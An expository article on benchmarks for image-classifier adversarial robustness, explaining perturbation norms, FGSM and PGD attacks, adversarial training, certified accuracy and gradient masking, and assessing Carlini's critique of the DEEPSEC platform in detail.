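# Benchmarks for the adversarial robustness of image classifiers: DEEPSEC, RealSafe, RobustBench and RobustART

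## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Today it is almost always a neural network. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier label it wrongly. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label pictures correctly despite such changes. Since 2019, several research groups have published benchmarks that try to measure it: DEEPSEC (2019), RealSafe (2020, later renamed ARES), RobustBench (2020), RobustART (2021) and ARES-Bench (2023). Robustness is hard to measure because a classifier is robust on a picture only if no permitted change makes it give the wrong label, and it is impossible to test every permitted change.

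An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and labels the picture with the class that has the highest logit. An attacker therefore only has to make the logit of one wrong class higher than that of the correct class.

Nearly all the test images come from four public collections of labelled images. MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that the benchmarks use has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly.

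### Norms, budgets and threat models

A norm measures how much an attacker has changed a picture. Let δ be the list of changes to the picture's values. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm of δ that the attacker is allowed.

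Computers commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most eight steps, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR.

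Neither of the two CIFAR budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, contains the other. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, far over 0.5. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which is far over 8/255. A score under one norm therefore can't be converted into a score under the other.

A budget also has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could label reliably. They used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, whose images are close to pure black and white, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

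A tester must specify more than the norm and the budget. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind RealSafe, divides the attacker's aims into untargeted (any wrong label will do) and targeted (one particular wrong label). It also distinguishes four levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and any defence mechanism. The other three levels describe black-box attackers. The first builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the target (a transfer attack). The second can query the target and read its output probabilities, and the third can query it but sees only the label.

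### A worked example

An example classifier has three inputs and no hidden layers. Its score is 0.5 times the first input, minus 0.3 times the second, plus 0.2 times the third, plus a constant. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so a picture that scores 0.02 gets label A.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the first and third inputs by ε and raises the second by ε. Each change lowers the score, for a total drop of ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, the score drops from 0.02 to −0.011 and the label flips to B. With ε = 4/255, about 0.016, the attacker can lower the score only to 0.004, so the label stays the same.

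If each input value can change by at most ε, the score of a linear classifier can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that for images, this sum grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01 each, changing every value by 8/255 can move the score by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by about 0.017, because each value is equally likely to go up or down and most of the contributions cancel. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail badly when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

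Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation has held up less well, although the attack they derived from it still works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network stops being linear on the path from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the path crosses many separate linear pieces.

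### Two attacks and one defence

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ does badly on picture x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM takes the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step:

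x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This reproduces the attack above on the three-input classifier, and it is the worst possible change for linear models of that kind. It may not be the worst change for a deep network, because it extrapolates from the slope at a single point, and the slope may change within the perturbation budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the slope each time:

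xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

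The same paper gave adversarial training the form in which most later work uses it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image at ε = 8/255. Their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

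The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. When the seven-step examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and when they came from a copy without adversarial training, it was 86.0%. All five figures are for the same weights and the same limit on perturbation size, so an accuracy under attack tells a reader very little unless the attack is stated.

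Adversarial training still requires extra computation and lowers clean accuracy. Every PGD step needs another pass through the network. Faster versions can collapse partway through training into a model with no real robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its strongest fast configuration avoided this failure only half the time without a guard against it. Even with the guard, it scored lower than a multi-step PGD method that used several times as much computation. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

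### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. For N test images,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) has label yᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The allowed changes include no change at all, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

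The trouble is in the words "for all". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output max(0, z). Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Katz and colleagues let the network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, one ReLU computes

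1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A last unit adds up the clauses. Its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. (A further gadget keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast general method for deciding whether any permitted input can drive a network's output to a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT fast as well. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the argument to finding the worst change inside a box, which is the shape of an ℓ∞ budget.

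Even approximating the smallest adversarial change is hard, at least for the ℓ1 norm. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a bound on this change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The paper also derived a stronger bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. That bound is no longer supported because an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported. The hardness results above do not depend on the hypothesis.

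These proofs build peculiar networks, but there is evidence that trained ones are hard to verify too. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result by Soltanalian that, under standard assumptions, exact verification stays hard even after random noise is added to every weight. Verification could also be slow in early practice. Katz and colleagues checked networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs and a handful of inputs. Their tool found an adversarial input in 135 seconds in one case, but in another it took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove that none existed for a single input point. Tools can now handle some image networks, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

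Testers bound a classifier's robust accuracy from above with attacks and from below with certification. An adversarial example proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when an attack finds none, the image counts as robust even if the attack was too weak. Certification counts an image as robust only when a program has proved that no allowed change alters the label.

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

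For the three-input classifier, both methods give the same answer because the range of the score is easy to compute exactly. In deeper networks, fast proofs lose precision. A common technique, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that ranges from 1 to 2, and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The true output is always 0.5. Interval bound propagation treats the two units as independent, so it combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gets a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Because this range includes negative scores, the method cannot certify the image, even though no input in the allowed range could make the score negative.

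Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on robust accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation size of 8/255. For the upper bound they used AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is also RobustBench's standard test. An adversarially trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove that any of the first ten images were robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis et al. put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. A second network with the same architecture, which they had trained to be easy to verify, had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. However, its clean accuracy was only 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network.

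Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound on robust accuracy in RobustBench, arguing that it is typically much tighter than the lower bound for models not trained for certification. That seems the right choice for comparing such models, but a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Gradient masking

The quickest way to get a high robustness score is to make the attack fail without making the model more robust. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

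Adding a rounding step in front of the three-input classifier can make it appear robust to FGSM at 8/255 while making it more vulnerable. If the step rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.05, and the picture's values are already such multiples, a tiny change to an input has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the original picture. But a shift of 0.031 moves each input more than halfway to the next multiple, so rounding increases the shift to 0.05, and the score falls by 0.05 instead of 0.031.

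*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. It found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model chosen in each defence's own paper. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without adversarial training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

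The gradients were often simple to repair. For a step such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged, which is enough to recover useful gradient signs. For defences that randomise the picture, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that run an inner loop so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrote the problem in other variables.

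Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a robustness test may be misleading. A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not succeed more often than a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. With an unlimited perturbation budget, every attack should always succeed. Most of these checks are easy to run, and a defence that fails one has probably made the tested attack ineffective without becoming robust. Passing them all does not prove robustness, and Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case.

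### Scoring several attacks at once

Any one attack may fail because of its own weaknesses, so testers run several. How they combine the results matters a great deal. For example, a classifier might label ten test images correctly and then be tested on them with three attacks that have the same budget.

| Attack | Images whose label it changes | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
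| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 70% |
| All three, keeping whichever works | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Each attack alone leaves 70% of the ten images correctly classified, so the average is also 70%. But a real attacker can try all three attacks on each image and needs only one to work, which leaves only image 10 correctly classified. Robust accuracy covers every allowed change, so 10% is the better estimate of it, though still only an upper bound. If all three attacks had fooled images 1, 2 and 3, the combined figure would have been 70%. The three separate results are the same in both cases, so a tester has to record which images survived every attack.

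Real attacks overlap more than these do, since many of them follow the same gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model that keeps 60.44% accuracy under FGSM, between 51% and 53% under each of three stronger single attacks, and 49.73% and 48.10% under two tests that combine several attacks. The strongest combination lowers accuracy about three points further than the strongest single attack. This drop is small compared with the imaginary case but large compared with the differences that researchers compete over. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a lead of 0.46 points over the strongest earlier fast training method.

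## DEEPSEC (2019) and the case against its results

By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defences, and they usually tested each new method on their own networks. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to provide a common test. They re-implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences in a single program and ran them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. That May, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who had co-written *Obfuscated Gradients* the year before, responded with *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), which he also presented as a poster at the same conference. He argued that the results misrepresent both the attacks and the defences. Most of his points hold up, though one or two are stronger than the evidence supports.

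### Attacks, defences and metrics

*A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, the project page of NESA, the research group behind DEEPSEC, lists eight of the attacks as untargeted and eight as targeted. The untargeted attacks include FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool sets no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches for one just large enough to alter the label. Two of the targeted attacks, LLC and ILLC, push an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, LLC in one step and ILLC in many small ones. JSMA, the only ℓ0 attack, changes a few pixel values at a time.

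Ten of the defences try to label adversarial examples correctly:

- Three are forms of adversarial training. Naive adversarial training mixes clean images with adversarial examples made in one step, ensemble adversarial training borrows examples from other networks, and PGD training follows Mądry and colleagues.
- Two act on gradients. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and input gradient regularisation penalises a network during training if small changes to the picture change its loss a lot.
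- Four alter the picture before the network labels it. One applies a set of transformations such as cropping and compression, and another resizes and pads the picture at random. PixelDefend moves the picture towards more probable pixel values, and thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros.
- Region-based classification labels many random points around the picture and takes a vote.

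The other three defences (LID, feature squeezing and MagNet) only try to detect adversarial examples, so that the system can reject them.

Ling and colleagues defined ten metrics for attacks and five for defences.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **Attacks** | |
| Misclassification ratio | Share of attacked images that get a wrong label (for targeted attacks, the label the attacker wanted) |
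| Confidence of the adversarial class | Average probability that the network gives to the wrong label |
| Confidence of the true class | Average probability that it still gives to the right label |
| Average ℓp distortion | Norm of the change, relative to the norm of the original picture |
| Structural similarity | A standard measure of how alike two pictures look |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance | Size of the change, with more weight on smooth areas, where people notice changes more easily |
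| Noise tolerance | Gap between the probability of the wrong label and that of the next most probable label |
| Robustness to blur | Share of adversarial examples that still work after blurring |
| Robustness to compression | Share that still work after image compression |
| Computation cost | Time needed to make one adversarial example |
| **Defences** | |
| Accuracy variance | Accuracy of the defended network minus that of the original one |
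| Rectify ratio | Share of test images that the original gets wrong and the defended network gets right |
| Sacrifice ratio | Share that the original gets right and the defended network gets wrong |
| Confidence variance | Average change in confidence on images that both networks get right |
| Output stability | Average distance between the two networks' full lists of class probabilities on those images |

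The attack metrics cover more than whether the label changes, because an attacker may also want other things. For instance, someone who uploads a picture to a website needs the alteration to the image to survive the site's compression.

All five defence metrics use clean images, so they measure a defence's side effects on normal performance rather than the protection it gives. Accuracy variance, despite its name, is a difference, the rectify ratio minus the sacrifice ratio. A defence that corrects the network's answers on 2% of the test images and makes them wrong on another 5% has an accuracy variance of −3 points. A defence with ratios of 10% and 13% has the same accuracy variance but changes far more of the network's answers, so it is useful to report the two ratios separately.

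### From 1,000 images to a score

DEEPSEC's measure of protection comes from a separate procedure with four steps.

1. The tester trains an ordinary network on each dataset and picks 1,000 test images at random from those that it labels correctly.
2. Each attack runs on this undefended network, and the program saves the altered pictures.
3. The tester applies each defence to the original network, in most cases by retraining it.
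4. Each defended network labels the saved pictures that fooled the undefended one.

The score of a defence against one attack is then

score = (successful adversarial examples that the defended network labels correctly) / (all successful adversarial examples of that attack)

On CIFAR-10, for example, ILLC succeeded on all 1,000 images against the undefended network. The PGD-trained network labelled 837 of the resulting images correctly, so its score against ILLC was 83.7%.

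This procedure takes little compute because each attack runs only once per dataset, no matter how many defences the tester compares. But the undefended network always scores 0%, because step 4 keeps only pictures that fooled it. Any other network will get some of those pictures right, even if it is no more robust, so nearly any change to the network looks like an improvement.

### What Ling and colleagues found

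On average, the defended networks correctly labelled 58.4% of the replayed adversarial examples. Naive adversarial training had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, ahead of PGD training. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less effective" against existing attacks, but that most defences advertised as universal work only against limited types of attack and in restricted settings.

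DEEPSEC reported that attacks face a trade-off between fooling the network and keeping the change hard to see. It also reported that adversarial examples from ℓ∞ attacks transfer to other networks much more often than those from ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks.

A good detector has a high true positive rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and a low false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags by mistake. LID had the highest average true positive rate, though Ling and colleagues judged all three detectors comparable in ability. They also found that larger changes to an image are not always easier to detect.

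Finally, Ling and colleagues let several defended networks vote on each picture. Voting did not improve overall accuracy, but it raised the lowest scores, as expected when an attack fools only one member of the group. An attacker who knows about the vote can try to fool most members at once, and DEEPSEC did not test this. Earlier work by He and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues cite, found that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

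### Replayed attacks

Carlini's most serious objection is that DEEPSEC tested defended networks only with adversarial examples made on another network, so every test was a transfer attack and none targeted the defended network directly. An unfinished draft of the critique compares this to using existing malware to test the security of a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but only until someone wrote a version for that computer.

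The three-input classifier from the previous section, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a second classifier has weights 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5 and gives the example picture the same score of 0.02. The attack that flipped the first classifier's label lowers the first and third inputs by 0.031 and raises the second by the same amount. These changes raise the second classifier's score from 0.02 to about 0.039, so DEEPSEC's procedure would make it look robust on this picture. But an attacker who works on the second classifier directly lowers the first two inputs and raises the third. Its score then drops to −0.011, the same as the first classifier's, so the two are equally easy to fool, but by different changes to the inputs.

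Ling and colleagues' own transfer tests give evidence that this happens with real networks. They retrained an undefended CIFAR-10 network from another random start and tested it on the saved adversarial examples. It labelled 86.9% of the DeepFool examples correctly, compared with 83.3% for the PGD-trained network. DeepFool stops as soon as a picture has crossed the boundary between two labels, so a network with a slightly different boundary will usually label the picture correctly. PGD training also lowers clean accuracy, which may explain why the PGD-trained network did worse than the retrained one. Because the undefended network scored higher, the PGD-trained network's score is not evidence that its defence works.

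Attacks designed for particular defences produce very different results from DEEPSEC's average of 58.4%. Athalye and colleagues had already tested six of DEEPSEC's 13 defences, or close versions of them, in 2018. The table compares their results with the accuracy each defence reached under its designers' own attacks.

| Defence | Dataset | Under the designers' attacks | Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
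|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| LID (detector) | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The rows use different networks and, in places, different datasets and norms, so they aren't a ranking of the defences. Still, only PGD training kept the accuracy its designers had reported. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack, to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

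LID failed even without an attack on the detector itself. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples on the original classifier, as DEEPSEC did, but kept altering each picture until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. LID could not detect these. Its designers had not intended it as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. DEEPSEC gave LID the highest average detection rate of the three detectors, so the problem was the choice of adversarial examples as well as the replaying.

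### Averages and minima

DEEPSEC summarises each defence by its average score over all attacks. Carlini objects that security depends on the worst case, since an attacker will choose whichever attack works. The example with attacks A, B and C in the previous section showed how far the average and the worst case can differ.

DEEPSEC's average also mixes norms, with about half of the weight on ℓ∞ attacks, 45% on ℓ2 attacks and 5% on the single ℓ0 attack. As Carlini explains, a score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a norm at random with these odds, and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. Nobody would attack a system that way. A defence that scored 90% against every ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack and 0% against the ℓ0 attack would average 85.5%, although anyone who used the ℓ0 attack would always succeed. Adding a second ℓ0 attack to DEEPSEC would also change the average,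 even though the defence stayed the same.

A reader can partly correct for this by comparing each defence's lowest score instead of its average. It makes sense to leave out one row of the CIFAR-10 results, which uses ε = 0.2, over six times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Naive adversarial training has the best average, but its lowest score in the remaining rows is 68.0%, compared with 69.9% for input gradient regularisation.

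The new order is not reliable either. If each of these scores is based on 1,000 images, the random choice of images alone gives the difference between them a standard error of about two points, and the observed difference is 1.9. The comparison shows only that the ranking depends on how one summarises the table. It does not show that input gradient regularisation works, because both scores come from replayed examples.

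The lowest score is also too generous, even as a measure of replayed attacks. As long as all attacks use the same images,

share of images that survive every attack ≤ lowest score under any one attack ≤ average score over all attacks

Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and, for each image, keeping the one that works best. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines that appeared three months before the critique, also recommends comparing attacks image by image, not only by their averages. DEEPSEC's published tables contain only totals per attack, so readers can't use them to find the best attack for each image.

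Carlini adds that naive adversarial training is strictly weaker than PGD training under every norm when tested with real attacks. If so, DEEPSEC's averages rank the two in the wrong order, though faults in the code may also have contributed to this.

### Faulty attacks and a weakened defence

No one can draw conclusions from an attack's failure unless the attack works on a network with no defence. Carlini compared several of DEEPSEC's attacks with other versions of the same attacks on MNIST, and found that FGSM, JSMA, PGD and BIM (PGD without the random starting point) were all weaker than they should have been.

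| Attack on an undefended MNIST network | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's version, same network) |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% (official version) |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% (earlier published work) |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% (earlier published work) |

The FGSM result is the most informative, because FGSM consists of a single formula and both versions attacked the same network. In the draft, Carlini describes copying the network's weights from DEEPSEC's software framework to the one supported by CleverHans, a public library of attacks. Carlini confirmed that both copies gave the same label with the same confidence on every training and test image. The CleverHans version of FGSM then reached a success rate of 61%. The same adversarial examples also had a 61% success rate on DEEPSEC's original network, so the copying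 could not explain why DEEPSEC's rate was lower. Carlini did not find the cause.

The evidence on BIM and PGD is weaker because the 100% figures come from other published work. But it would be odd for a correct version of PGD to fail on more than one in six images with such a large budget against an undefended network.

Mistakes also weakened at least one of the defences. Carlini lists three differences between DEEPSEC's PGD training and the method of Mądry and colleagues:

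- Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, while DEEPSEC mixed in clean images.
- They stressed that robust networks need a large capacity, and DEEPSEC used a small network.
- They trained for 83 epochs (passes through the training data), which the draft specifies as the figure for MNIST. DEEPSEC stopped after 20.

Carlini suggests that these changes may be why naive adversarial training came out ahead. This is plausible, but nobody has isolated their effect. The replay procedure alone could produce the same ranking. It doesn't measure resistance to attacks aimed at the defended network, which PGD training is meant to provide, but it does penalise PGD training's loss of clean accuracy, because the undefended network labels all 1,000 original images correctly.

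Carlini examined four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. The critique did not check the other 12 attacks and 12 defences. They may contain fewer errors, but the flaws in the first five are reason enough not to trust the rest without testing. CleverHans already had correct public versions of these five, but Ling and colleagues did not compare their own versions with them.

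The draft also lists places where the published settings and the code disagree. One attack, a variant of FGSM that begins with a random step, has ε = 0.05 in the paper and ε = 0.1 in the code's instructions. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change, the paper gives a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, while the code uses the correct range of 0 to 1. The paper also omits the number of steps used in the gradient-based attacks. Carlini dropped these points from the final version. Most are minor, but the missing step counts would make it hard to repeat the experiments from the paper alone.

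### Budgets that are too large

Ling and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, about three and six times the 0.031 that PGD training on CIFAR-10 is meant to withstand. Carlini notes in the draft that people often struggle to label CIFAR-10 images correctly after changes of 0.1. At that size, a wrong label from the network is not clearly a mistake.

Some of the tests went up to ε = 0.6. Carlini objects that ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. At 0.6, the attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to replace the picture with a copy of any other picture at one fifth of its contrast. A classifier that gave this copy the first picture's label would be wrong by any normal standard, but DEEPSEC would count it as robust.

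On MNIST, the attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with a budget of 0.2. A competent attacker's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows the smaller change. The draft attributes the drop to FGSM, the attack used in these tests, which always takes one step of the full length. That step can carry the picture past a region that the network mislabels and into one that it labels correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes among its basic checks that a larger budget does not lower the success rate. Testers who find that it does should look for a problem in the attack before they draw any conclusion about the network.

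Several of DEEPSEC's attacks have no budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack and two others keep changing the picture until the label flips, while trying to keep the change small. With enough changes, they can always succeed, because they can turn the picture into a real example of another class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends reporting the size of the change for such attacks instead of the success rate. DEEPSEC measured distortion as one of its ten attack metrics, but its scores for defences treated attacks with and without a budget alike.

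Ling and colleagues also tested defences against types of change that the designers had never claimed their defences could withstand. For example, they ran attacks that minimise other norms against PGD training with an ℓ∞ budget. Athalye and colleagues agree that such training gives only limited protection under other norms. These tests are useful because real attackers do not have to stay within a defence's intended range, but a low score outside that range does not contradict the designers' claims. Carlini asks only that testers state when they have changed the threat model.

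### Unequal samples and missing error bars

DEEPSEC tests defenses only on the adversarial examples that fooled the undefended network, so each attack has its own set of test images. This can make a weak attack look strong. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network scored 61.2% against the one-step attack LLC and 83.7% against its multi-step version, ILLC, which suggests that the one-step attack is more dangerous, although earlier work had found the opposite.

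| Attack | Examples that fooled the undefended network | Of these, examples that also fooled the PGD-trained network | Success rate in DEEPSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 52 | 38.8% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% |

LLC fooled the undefended network on only 134 of the 1,000 images, and DEEPSEC tested the PGD-trained network on only those 134 altered images. If none of the other 866 would have fooled it, LLC's success rate over all 1,000 images was 5.2%, about a third of ILLC's. The true rate could be somewhat higher. The 134 images were probably close to the boundary between two labels in both networks, which would explain why so many of the examples transferred.

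The same problem affects comparisons between attacks throughout DEEPSEC's results. Comparisons between defences under a single attack are safer, because every defended network labels the same pictures. But when Ling and colleagues average over attacks, they weight each attack equally, so the 134 examples from LLC together count as much as the 1,000 from ILLC.

DEEPSEC also gives no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. That variation is too small to explain why a correct version reached 66%, but it is large enough to make many comparisons between attacks uninformative. If other attacks vary as much, two single runs have to differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

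This much variation is suspicious. FGSM involves no random choices, and drawing a fresh set of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else in the code or the setup must have changed between runs, and the critique does not identify it.

The detection results have a related weakness, which Carlini describes only in the draft. Each detector has a threshold for how suspicious an image must look to be flagged. Lowering it catches more adversarial examples but also flags more clean images, which raises the false positive rate. Ling and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rates equal by adjusting the detectors separately for each attack, but the rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector may therefore have a higher detection rate only because its threshold was lower.

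Tuning the detector separately to each attack is a problem even if the rates match. In practice, the defender has to choose a threshold before any attack arrives, and the attacker can then adapt to it.

### The authors' side

Ling and colleagues described their attacker as "non-adaptive and white-box" and did not claim to have tested adaptive attacks. They meant someone who has full knowledge of the original network but does not know that a defence is in place. Such attackers exist. For example, a company might take a public network, add a defence and keep the result secret. An attacker with only the public version would then have to do what Ling and colleagues did.

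Carlini replies that "white-box" normally refers to the network under attack. A non-adaptive white-box attacker would run standard PGD on the defended network, using its weights but not adapting the attack to the defence. DEEPSEC's attacker has no access to the defended network and cannot even query it. Carlini is right about the terminology. More importantly, the claim that all the defences are "more or less effective against existing attacks" is much broader than the declared threat model supports. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both existed in 2019, and they are ordinarily run directly on the defended network.

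Carlini in turn overstates one point, claiming that most of the defences offer 0% robustness to the best known attacks and citing *Obfuscated Gradients*. That paper covers only six of the 13 defences. Three of the six fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues tested them without adversarial training, two fell to single figures, and PGD training held up. Carlini and Wagner had shown separately that MagNet is not robust either. These results still refute the claim that all the defences work, but they do not show that most of them have 0% robustness.

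Carlini advises readers to disregard DEEPSEC's main tables on defences, except as measurements of how well adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends transfer attacks as one of several tests, partly because they can expose gradient masking. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples from another network, a sign that the white-box attack had failed.

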